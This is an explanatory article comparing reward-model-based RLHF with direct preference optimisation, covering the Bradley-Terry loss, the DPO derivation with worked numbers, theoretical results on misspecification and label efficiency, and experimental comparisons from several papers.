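# Reward models in RLHF: when the reward-modelling step is worth its extra error and instability

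## What does a reward model do in RLHF, and how can training do without one?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model on people's judgements of its output. Developers apply it to language models that have already learned to predict text, because predicting the next word of a web page is a different task from answering a question well. In the usual version, people compare answers, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those comparisons. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The language model being trained, called the policy, then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

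A reward model is one kind of utility model, a function that assigns each outcome a number for how much someone values it. A chess program can take its reward from the rules of chess, but text has no such rules. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that when writing an answer is treated as a decision problem, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and only the reward is missing. The reward has to come from data about people.

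*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed the modern form of the method on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. A network learned a reward function from their choices while the policy trained on the network's current predictions. The reward model was meant to reduce human labelling, because reinforcement learning needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could pay people to score. With a learned reward, the contractors had to judge less than 1% of that experience. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a language model, GPT-2. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can train on the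 same labels without a reward model.

### The pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version of RLHF that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT, and most later accounts follow it.

OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, which are good answers written by labellers, using about 13,000 prompts. One copy of the resulting supervised model is the starting point for the policy. In the standard setup, another copy stays frozen as the reference policy, and developers measure how far training has moved the first copy away from it.

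Next, the model produces several answers to a prompt and labellers rank them by preference. OpenAI's reward-model dataset held 33,000 prompts. Ranking answers is easier than writing an ideal one, and it also works better than marking them out of ten. Ziegler's team found in early trials that people could not give consistent fine-grained scores.

The third step turns the rankings into a reward model. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. To connect that number to people's choices they need an assumption about how choices arise, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two scores:

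$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *r* is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0. Since σ(1 − 0) is 0.73, people prefer A 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' Elo ratings giving the odds of a win. Adding 10 to both rewards would not change the probability, so comparisons can reveal only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, not the absolute level of a reward.

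Fitting the reward model means minimising this loss over the labelled pairs, where *y*<sub>w</sub> is the answer that the labeller chose and *y*<sub>l</sub> the one that lost:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the other, and it grows quickly when the order is wrong. In the example, a model that gives A and B equal scores has a loss of 0.69 on every pair. If the votes split 73 to 27 in favor of A, a model that scores A higher by 1 has an average loss of 0.58. Widening the gap to 3 raises the average to 0.86, because each of the 27 votes for B then adds a large loss. The average is lowest at a gap of 1, so minimizing the loss turns a 73 to 27 split into a reward difference of 1.

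In the last step the policy trains against the finished reward model. The objective has two terms:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the answers that the policy π<sub>θ</sub> writes. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of the reference policy π<sub>ref</sub>, and β sets the penalty's weight. Suppose the reference policy gives A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, and β is 0.5. A policy identical to the reference has an objective of 0.20. A policy that always answers A gets the full reward of 1 but has a penalty of about 0.80, so its objective is also about 0.20. The best policy gives A with a probability between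 0.2 and 1.

The penalty is used mainly because the reward model is only reliable on text like the text it was trained on. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards answers that score well because the reward model is wrong about them, a problem called over-optimisation. The penalty also preserves variety. In Ziegler's experiments, where labellers judged only qualities such as cheerfulness, it also kept the text coherent and on topic.

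Generating text is a series of discrete choices, so developers cannot differentiate this objective directly. They usually use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in practice, the reward arrives once, at the end of the answer, while the KL penalty applies to each token. OpenAI ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model to judge the answers.

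A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy any further. In best-of-n sampling, the developer samples n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. With the reference policy above, five samples include at least one A about 67% of the time. This method requires generating n answers for every query.

### Direct preference optimisation in four steps

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same objective and Bradley-Terry assumption. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues is short enough to follow using the numbers already given.

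**1. Solve for the best policy.** For any reward *r*, the KL-regularised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The policy π\* maximizes the objective because the objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and π\*. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. To calculate π\*, we multiply each answer's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then rescale the results to sum to one. With β = 0.5, the products are 0.2 × e² = 1.48 for A (reward 1) and 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.80 for B (reward 0). Their sum, *Z*, is 2.28, so the best policy answers A with probability 0.65 and B with probability 0.35. Its objective is 0.41, compared with 0.20 for the reference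 policy. A β of 0.1 would raise A's probability above 0.999, while a β of 5 would raise it only to 0.23.

Ziegler and colleagues had already written down this formula in 2019 and used it to estimate how far their PPO runs fell short of the optimum. The formula is of little use for finding the policy directly, because *Z* is a sum over every answer the model could give.

**2. Turn the formula round.** Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy:

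$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is 0.5 × log(0.65/0.2) = 0.59 for A and 0.5 × log(0.35/0.8) = −0.41 for B. The second term is 0.41 for both, so the terms add up to the rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B.

**3. The constant cancels.** *Z* depends on the prompt and not on the answer, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between answers to the same prompt. Subtracting B's reward from A's therefore removes *Z*, leaving 0.59 − (−0.41) = 1, and σ(1) is again 0.73. We can now predict the labellers' choices from two log-ratios without computing *Z*.

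**4. Train the policy as a classifier.** What remains is to put the trainable policy where π\* stood and to fit it to the labelled pairs, with the loss that previously served the reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

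At the start the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. When A reaches 0.65, the loss has fallen to 0.58, the same minimum as before. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, by an amount that depends on how wrongly the policy orders the pair. When Rafailov's team left out this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

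DPO trains an implicit reward model, which the policy itself defines. The reward for an answer is β log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>), which measures how much more probable the policy makes that answer than the reference policy does. One can compute this quantity for any answer, and it serves as the reward in the Bradley-Terry model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore calls it a common misunderstanding that DPO has no reward model. The older pipeline uses an explicit reward model, which is a separate network. Whether the two learn equally well from the same labels is a further question.

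### Two choices, not one

Besides having no separate reward model, the original DPO differs from PPO-based RLHF in where its training answers come from. The original DPO is offline, which means it trains on a fixed set of answers, often from an older or different model, while PPO is online and scores new answers from the current policy. If PPO does better in a comparison, the cause could therefore be the reward model or the fresher data.

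The choices come apart in practice:

| | Fixed answers (offline) | Fresh answers (online) |
|---|---|---|
| **No separate reward model** | DPO on human-labelled pairs | DPO on new pairs labelled by a general-purpose language model, or by the policy's own implicit reward |
| **Separate reward model** | DPO on pairs that a reward model ranked before training | RLHF with PPO; online DPO with a reward model |

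Some existing methods belong in the top right cell. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes a method that samples two answers from the current policy and prompts an existing language model to choose between them. *SAIL* (2026), a paper on image generators, points to methods that also drop the separate judge and have the DPO model label its own samples.

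Online DPO with a reward model, in the bottom right cell, most clearly shows that the choices are separate, because it combines DPO's loss with the explicit scorer that DPO was meant to remove. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a recipe that samples several answers from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, applies the DPO loss to that pair, and repeats with new samples.

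*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this setup to vary only the freshness of the answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on ordinary user requests, and the same off-the-shelf reward model, Athene-RM-8B, ranked the answers in every run. The answers came from the initial model throughout (offline DPO), from a copy refreshed at every step (online DPO), or from a copy refreshed every five or ten steps. Online DPO scored more than 50% higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval and roughly 45% higher on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a stronger language model judges the answers. Refreshing every five or ten steps did about as well as refreshing at every step. GRPO, a relative of PPO that uses the raw scores instead of pairs, also did about as well. In these experiments, which used only one base model, the freshness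 of the answers mattered far more than the choice of loss.

Ziegler's team used "online" in an older, potentially misleading sense, to mean collecting new *human* labels during training and refitting the reward model to them. Their "offline" runs still used PPO on fresh answers but kept the reward model fixed. The two approaches did equally well on style tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the online version 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction and 64% according to its results table.

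### What the separate model buys and costs

The first advantage of an explicit reward model is that developers can reuse it. It can score answers to prompts that no labeller has seen, as OpenAI's did for 31,000 prompts, and it can later rank samples or train another policy. *GIFT* (2025) notes that standard DPO learns only from the pairs it has. An implicit reward can also be used for some of these tasks, but computing it takes two language models, the policy and its reference.

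The second is inspection. Anyone who has the reward model can give it two texts and see which scores higher. Because the model was fitted to particular people's choices, its scores may also reveal something about those people.

The drawback of a reward model is that it adds error to preference labels that are already noisy. On four-way comparisons of sentiment, where guessing would give 25% agreement, Ziegler and his co-authors agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time. DPO trains on similarly noisy labels, but the two-stage method adds an approximation because the policy trains on a network's estimate of the labels. Training then pushes the policy toward answers for which that estimate is high.

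The last drawback is instability. Rafailov's team introduced DPO to replace a procedure they called "complex and often unstable", and Ziegler's team had reported that runs with the same β but different seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) could end at quite different distances from the reference policy. DPO can also be unstable. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw learning suddenly diverge in DPO runs, and had to adjust the optimiser's settings to make this less frequent.

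## Does the extra step lose information or save data?

The case against training a reward model begins with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. According to this theorem, a calculation on data cannot produce more information about the data's source than the data already held. Fitting a reward model to people's labels is such a calculation. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use the inequality to ask why training a reward model first should ever work better than training on the labels directly. Scoring fresh answers with the reward model adds no information about people's preferences, because the scores come from the same labels.

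A reward model could lose information about people's preferences. In the earlier example, 73% of people preferred answer A to answer B, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. A reward model that could not produce a difference above 0.5 would predict at most 62%, and a policy trained only on its scores could not recover the other 11 percentage points. DPO trains on the original votes instead of a reward model's scores.

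The inequality also applies to DPO, though, since DPO computes its policy from the labels too. It shows that no method can beat the best possible use of the labels, but not that DPO achieves this. It also doesn't account for how many labels a method needs before its estimates become accurate. A reward model could therefore still help by making better use of the labels or by needing fewer of them.

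### When both routes reach the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, two-stage RLHF and direct training on the preference pairs return the same policy. Their first theorem leaves out the reference policy and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. Every policy then defines a score for an answer, the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The theorem assumes that the reward model can represent exactly the scores the available policies define, and that both training stages find their true optimum.

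Fitting the reward model selects the score that makes the labels most probable, and by assumption this score is the log-probability of some available policy. The reinforcement-learning stage then targets the policy whose probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the score, which is that same policy. Direct training selects it too, because it maximises the same likelihood over the same set of policies. This equivalence holds for any number of pairs, however poorly they cover the possible answers.

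A second theorem restores the reference policy, so that direct training becomes DPO. It also assumes that the network can represent the policy that fits the pairs best out of all conceivable policies. The two-answer example satisfies this assumption because a policy there can give A any probability. RLHF and DPO both end at 0.65.

Language models may not meet these conditions. A reward model and a policy may not be able to represent the same scores even if they start from the same pretrained network, because the policy's implicit reward has to be a sum of terms from separate next-token distributions. The networks can also differ in size. For example, OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

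### When one of the models is too limited

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop the assumption that both networks can represent their targets. Misspecification is the case in which no setting of a model's parameters can do so. To isolate its effect they assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, and they judge a policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty. Four cases follow:

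| | The reward model can represent the true reward | The reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **The policy network can represent the optimal policy** | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF does no better and can do worse |
| **The policy network cannot** | RLHF reaches the best available policy; DPO does no better and can do worse | Either can win; they tie if both networks can represent the same scores |

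An example with one prompt and three answers shows where the gaps come from. The true reward is 12 for answers 1 and 2 and 0 for answer 3. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, so its value is 8. With β set to 1, the best conceivable policy splits its probability almost entirely between answers 1 and 2 and has a value of 11.59.

Now suppose that the policy network is too limited. It can shift probability between answers 1 and 2, but neither can be more than about 55 times as probable as the other, and the probability of answer 3 always equals the geometric mean of theirs. RLHF, given the correct rewards, maximises the value within these limits. It shifts as much probability as it can to one of the good answers, say answer 1, and ends with probabilities of 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12. This makes answer 2 rare, but it also makes answer 3, the bad answer, rarer, so the value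 rises to 9.93.

DPO stays at the reference policy, which has a value of 8. In the labelled pairs, answer 1 nearly always beats answer 3, answer 2 nearly always beats answer 3, and answers 1 and 2 tie. Any shift towards answer 1 fits the first comparison better but the second worse by a larger amount, so the loss is lowest at the reference policy. Fresh data does not help. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO stops at the same point even with PILAF, a sampling scheme that other researchers designed to bring online DPO closer to the RLHF objective.

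Moving the restriction from the policy to the reward model reverses the result. Suppose the policy is free, but the reward model must score answer 3 at the average of the other two. The same comparisons then cancel in the reward model, which gives all three answers equal scores. RLHF therefore keeps the reference policy and stays at 8, while DPO fits the free policy directly to the pairs and reaches 11.59.

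When neither the reward model nor the policy can represent its target exactly, but both can represent the same scores, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, though neither finds the optimum. This extends the equivalence of Swamy and colleagues to a case that their second theorem excludes. Online DPO can beat both. With true rewards of 24, 12 and 0 and the restricted policy from before, RLHF and offline DPO reach a value of about 15.6, while online DPO reaches about 20.3. As the online policy moves towards answer 1, it samples fewer pairs that contain answer 2, so the poor fit on those pairs has less influence.

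A network that can represent strictly more than the other does not guarantee a better outcome. In one construction, the reward model can express only a single, incorrect reward function, but that function happens to push the policy in a useful direction, and RLHF scores 0.729 against 0.667 for DPO. Such cases are artificial and prove only that no general ranking exists. In the most realistic case, neither model is expressive enough.

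### DPO as a misspecified estimator

In the three-answer example, DPO failed to improve the policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can also make a policy worse, even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

They start with what DPO estimates. A policy network with a limited number of parameters can produce only some of the possible reward functions as its implicit reward. DPO selects the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, measured by the KL divergence for each pair of answers, weighted by how often that pair appears in the data. If the policy can produce the true reward, the weights do not matter, because DPO can match every pair at once. Otherwise, the weights determine how DPO trades off errors across pairs.

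Suppose answers 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e<sup>θ</sup>, e<sup>−θ</sup> and 1. It starts at θ = 0, with an average reward of 1. Almost all labelled pairs compare answer 1 with answer 3. Labellers prefer answer 1, so DPO raises θ until the implicit reward difference between the two is close to the true difference of 1. With β at 10, this happens at θ = 0.1. But raising θ also lowers the probability of answer 2, the best answer, and the average reward drops to about 0.97.

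A policy trained on the correct rewards would move the other way, to a θ of about −0.05 and an average reward of about 1.02. DPO would also have moved in the right direction if most of the pairs had compared answers 1 and 2, so the outcome depends on which comparisons the developers collected. A starting policy that gives every answer a reasonable probability does not solve this, since the one here gives each answer a probability of one third.

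The analysis uses a linear approximation that is accurate only for large β, when the policy stays close to the reference. It also assumes that RLHF has an accurate reward model. A reward model that could not represent the true reward would involve the same kind of compromise, which would also depend on the choice of pairs, as in the earlier case of the restricted reward model. The objection to DPO is therefore strongest when the reward is easier to represent than the policy.

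Gopalan and colleagues also propose AuxDPO, a fix for DPO that does not need a reward model. It adds one adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training answer. These numbers can account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, and a penalty limits how much they account for the part that should change the policy. After training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 39.3% of the questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark correctly with AuxDPO and 27.1% with ordinary DPO, compared with 25.4% before training. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, the scores were 52.0% with AuxDPO and 46.6% with DPO. Some of DPO's weakness therefore seems fixable within direct training. But the language-model experiments compared AuxDPO only with DPO and two of its variants, so they do not show how much of the performance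 gap between DPO and two-stage RLHF it closes.

### Why the policy has the harder target

Which network is more likely to fall short in practice? Shi and colleagues argue that it is the policy, because a language model writes one token at a time. The optimal policy has to give each token a probability that reflects everything that could follow it:

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;e^{\,q^*(y_t)/\beta}$$

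$$q^*(y_t)=\begin{cases} r^*(x,y) & \text{if } y_t \text{ ends the answer}\\[4pt] \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\,q^*(s)/\beta}\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *y*<sub>t</sub> is the next token, *y*<sub><t</sub> is the text before it, *r*\* is the true reward of the finished answer, and *s* is a possible following token. The value function *q*\* rates an unfinished answer by the rewards that may still come. It is calculated backwards from the end of the answer, averaging at each step over what the reference policy would write next.

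In a simple example with β = 1, a response can open with either of two words. Either opening can lead to a good ending, with a reward of 2, or a bad one, with a reward of 0. The reference policy produces the good ending 10% of the time after the first word and 50% of the time after the second. The values of the two words are log(0.1 × e² + 0.9) = 0.49 and log(0.5 × e² + 0.5) = 1.43. The optimal policy therefore makes the second word about 2.6 times as probable, relative to the first, as the reference policy did. A reward model only has to learn the rewards for the two endings, while the policy's target also depends on the reference policy's probabilities.

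The policy in RLHF ultimately has to learn this target too, but from different data. DPO has to infer the values from labelled pairs, while RLHF uses the labelled pairs only to learn the reward and can then work out the consequences from as many unlabelled samples as the developer can generate. If the extra step saves anything, it reduces the number of labels needed by using more computation.

Shi and colleagues suggest that this is why a small reward model often works acceptably while a small policy does not. The sizes of InstructGPT's two models fit this explanation. However, Swamy and colleagues say it is common practice to use a reward model at least as complex as the policy, and they develop a related hypothesis about problems whose answers are easier to check than to produce.

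### A test of the four cases

To test the predictions, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, a language model with 774 million parameters, on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests. They used an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward so they could measure every policy against it. They compared RLHF with online DPO and ran each experiment with three seeds.

Shi and colleagues weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers. For a weak reward model, they trained only the output layer and the last block of the network. The strong reward model was the true scorer. RLHF did better than online DPO when the reward model was strong and the policy was weak. Online DPO did better when the reward model was weak, with either a full or a weakened policy. When both were weakened, they attribute RLHF's worse result to the reward model being more limited than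 the policy.

When neither was weakened, the theory predicts that RLHF and online DPO have the same optimum but approach it differently. The online DPO objective approximates the RLHF objective less well when rewards are large. As predicted, RLHF's advantage grew as the reward multiplier rose from 0.4 to 1 to 4.

These results agree with the table, but the conditions favoured a clean result. The "strong reward" runs used the true scorer, which no developer has, so they tested the second stage of RLHF without the errors of the first. GPT-2-large is also very small by current standards. Shi and colleagues also apply their scheme to larger published experiments. For example, they attribute DPO's win over PPO in the original paper by Rafailov's team to a weak reward model. This is plausible, but they explained the result after it was known, and without an independent measure of which network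 was too limited, the scheme can fit either result.

### How many labels could the step save?

So far we have assumed unlimited data. With a finite number *n* of labelled pairs, a network will estimate its target with some error even if it can represent that target, and the simpler target should need fewer labels.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, made an early comparison of this kind. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of *d*<sub>R</sub> features and that the log-probabilities of the policy depend in the same way on *d*<sub>P</sub> features. They measure how far the average true reward of the trained policy falls below the best possible. Both methods lose something to the KL penalty. Leaving that term and all constants aside, the shortfalls are of the order of

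$$\text{RLHF: }\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: }\frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

With 100 features each and 20,000 pairs, the RLHF term is 0.071. The DPO term is 0.01 for a β of 0.5 and 0.1 for a β of 0.05. A larger β shrinks the DPO term but increases the loss from the KL penalty, and DPO cannot avoid that loss by setting β to zero. The best balance is a β of about √(*d*<sub>P</sub>/*n*), which makes the DPO term 0.071 too. Any difference between the two terms then comes from the number of features. If the reward depended on only 25, the RLHF term would halve to 0.035.

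Nika and colleagues also find that RLHF has the advantage when there are fewer pairs than features, which they consider the usual situation for language models. Their bounds are weak evidence for this. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can fall short by more than 1, and the RLHF bound, ignoring constants, exceeds 1 as soon as *n* drops below *d*<sub>R</sub>. Their result for a reward that is not a weighted sum of the features is more useful. In that case, RLHF has an additional error that more data cannot remove, whereas DPO can reduce its additional error by lowering β as the data grow. This agrees with the restricted reward model case in Shi's table.

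In that comparison, RLHF saves labels only if the reward has fewer features than the policy. Shi and colleagues show that it can save labels even when both have the same number. They consider answers of two tokens, each with *d* features, and a true reward in which only *k* of the first token's features matter. The second token's score includes a component that depends only on the first token. The reward model can represent that component using the second token's features. The policy can't, because adding the same amount to the score of every possible second token leaves their probabilities unchanged. The policy has to include the component in its choice of the first token, where it can involve all *d* features, so the policy's target is not sparse even though the reward is.

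The error here is the average squared mistake in the reward difference between the two answers of a pair. For DPO it is at least of the order of *d*/*n*, whatever estimator one uses. For the reward model it can fall to the order of *k* log *d* / *n*. With *d* = 100, *k* = 5 and *n* = 20,000, and constants ignored:

$$\frac{d}{n}=\frac{100}{20{,}000}=0.0050 \qquad\qquad \frac{k\log d}{n}=\frac{5\times 4.6}{20{,}000}\approx 0.0012$$

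The reward model's error is about a quarter of DPO's, so DPO would need more than four times as many labels to match it. A *k* of 5 in 100 is not unreasonable, since Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features.

The advantage depends heavily on the method used to fit the reward model. The rate of *k* log *d* / *n* is for an estimator that finds the best set of *k* features, and there are about 75 million ways to choose 5 features from 100. A faster method penalises the total size of the weights, but its guaranteed error is √(*k* log *d* / *n*), or 0.034 in the example, which is worse than DPO's 0.0050. The lower bound for DPO applies only when *n* is at least on the order of *d*², and in that range the faster method's guarantee is always worse than DPO's rate. The faster method may perform better than its guarantee, but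 the proof does not show that it does. With the ordinary reward-model loss, the same analysis guarantees only *d*/*n*, the same rate as DPO.

The task is also very specific. Shi and colleagues designed the features so that the policy's target would not be sparse, used pairs in which the second token repeats the first, and fixed the second token's parameters at their true values. The theorem does not extend directly to three or more tokens. If the model instead chose the whole answer at once from a linear score, the reward and the policy would share parameters and the difference would disappear. A smaller reward error does not improve the policy by the same proportion. With the same numbers, Shi and colleagues' bounds on the policy's shortfall are about 0.34 for RLHF and 0.5 for DPO.

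Their experiment on sample size is closer to practice. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same fine-tuned GPT-2-large, using 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. One set of labels recorded which answer was better, and another recorded which was safer. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit model did better than the implicit one on both sets, even though every model had reached at least 85% accuracy on its training data. Because both kinds of model were trained under the same settings, the result supports the general idea that the reward is easier to learn than the policy, but it is weaker evidence for the particular rates in the theorem.

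All of these analyses assume that labels follow a Bradley-Terry model with one true reward. Swamy and colleagues consider that assumption unreasonable when the labels combine many people's judgements, as they do in large datasets. When the assumption fails, the reward model is misspecified whatever its size, and so is the implicit reward that DPO fits to the same labels.

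## Does training a reward model first produce a better policy?

According to the theorems, either method can produce the better policy, so the answer has to come from experiments. When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they reported that it matched or beat PPO-based RLHF with almost no tuning. Most later comparisons favour the two-stage method, but the size of its lead varies widely, and a typical comparison changes the scorer, the training answers and the optimiser at once.

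### PPO against DPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked why DPO models often led academic benchmarks when OpenAI and Anthropic had trained ChatGPT and Claude with PPO. Part of the reason was that PPO needs careful tuning. It did best with large batches, normalised estimates of how much better than expected each answer scored, and a reference policy that slowly follows the policy in training. With these settings, PPO beat DPO in all their experiments, on dialogue and code.

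On CodeContests, a set of competitive-programming problems, their 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4% of problems when allowed to submit ten of 1,000 sampled programs for each. AlphaCode, an earlier 41-billion-parameter system, solved 16.4%. This comparison provides little evidence about reward models, because AlphaCode is not a DPO model and developers can score programs by running tests, without training a network to predict preferences.

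Xu and colleagues also offer a reason for DPO's weakness. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B with probability 0.5 each and never gives answer C. The only labelled pair prefers A to B. DPO's loss depends on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for A and B, so it is equally low for a policy that always gives A and for one that gives A 10% of the time and C 90%. RLHF rules out the second policy because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that sometimes gives C.

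Real language models give every answer some probability, so the problem is milder for them. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of an answer outside the labelled pairs from 0.11 to 0.23. The explicit reward model overrated such answers too, but PPO kept their probabilities down because it computes its KL penalty on the policy's own samples. PPO's advantage in this simulation came from sampling fresh answers, since the reward model was no better than DPO at judging them.

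Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a broader comparison with TÜLU 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. For each of five preference datasets, they trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO. For PPO, they fitted the reward model to the same preference pairs and took prompts from the same dataset. They scored the policies on 11 benchmarks, ranging from coding to safety. The starting model averaged 56.8 across these benchmarks.

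| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO in every comparison, but by only 0.7 points on average. The choice of data mattered far more, with the average score of the DPO policies ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

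The average gain is small, but the differences in individual categories are larger and go in both directions. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 1.3 points better at reasoning, but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead on safety comes almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where DPO lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 and PPO lowered it to 79.4. On the other four datasets, their safety scores were within a point of each other. The PPO policies were far more likely to write out their reasoning before answering a maths problem, which may account for some of the gain in reasoning.

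### Separating the scorer from the fresh answers

In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, using fresh answers mattered far more than the choice of optimiser. All of the runs used an explicit reward model, so they cannot show whether the policy needed one.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained an explicit and an implicit reward model on UltraFeedback, both from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They then ran two more rounds of DPO on fresh answers, varying only which reward model chose the better and worse answer for each prompt. They measured the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

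| Stage | Implicit scorer | Explicit scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| After offline DPO | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| After one round on fresh answers | 11.0% | 13.6% |
| After two rounds | 11.1% | 13.9% |

Fresh answers added about one point without a separate reward model, and an explicit reward model added 2.7 more. The one point may overstate the effect of fresh answers, because the later rounds also used new prompts. The results come from one small model on one benchmark, but they are fairly direct evidence that an explicit reward model adds a benefit beyond that of fresh answers.

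A better explicit reward model does not necessarily produce a better policy. When Ivison and colleagues enlarged theirs from 13 to 70 billion parameters, the gain from best-of-n selection over the starting model rose from 5.8 points to 10.3, but the policy's average after PPO rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that benefit was in mathematics, where accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, rose from 53% to 58%. When they instead trained the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a wider mix of data, its score on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 61.0 to 79.8, but the resulting policy was slightly worse, at 61.6. These results suggest that how accurately the reward model ranks answers does not fully explain PPO's lead.

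### The same optimiser and the same labels

Swamy and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled comparison. They used DPO in both arms, so the choice of optimiser could not explain any difference between them. The policies were Pythia language models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts. At each size, both arms started from the same model, fine-tuned on about 117,000 example summaries, and used the same set of about 93,000 human-labelled pairs.

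In the offline arm, they ran ordinary DPO on those pairs. In the online arm, they first trained an explicit reward model on the pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned model. They then sampled 25 summaries of each post from the starting policy, ranked them with the reward model, and used the top and bottom summaries as a new training pair. They ran DPO on the new pairs with the same settings and number of updates as in the offline arm, without sampling new summaries during training.

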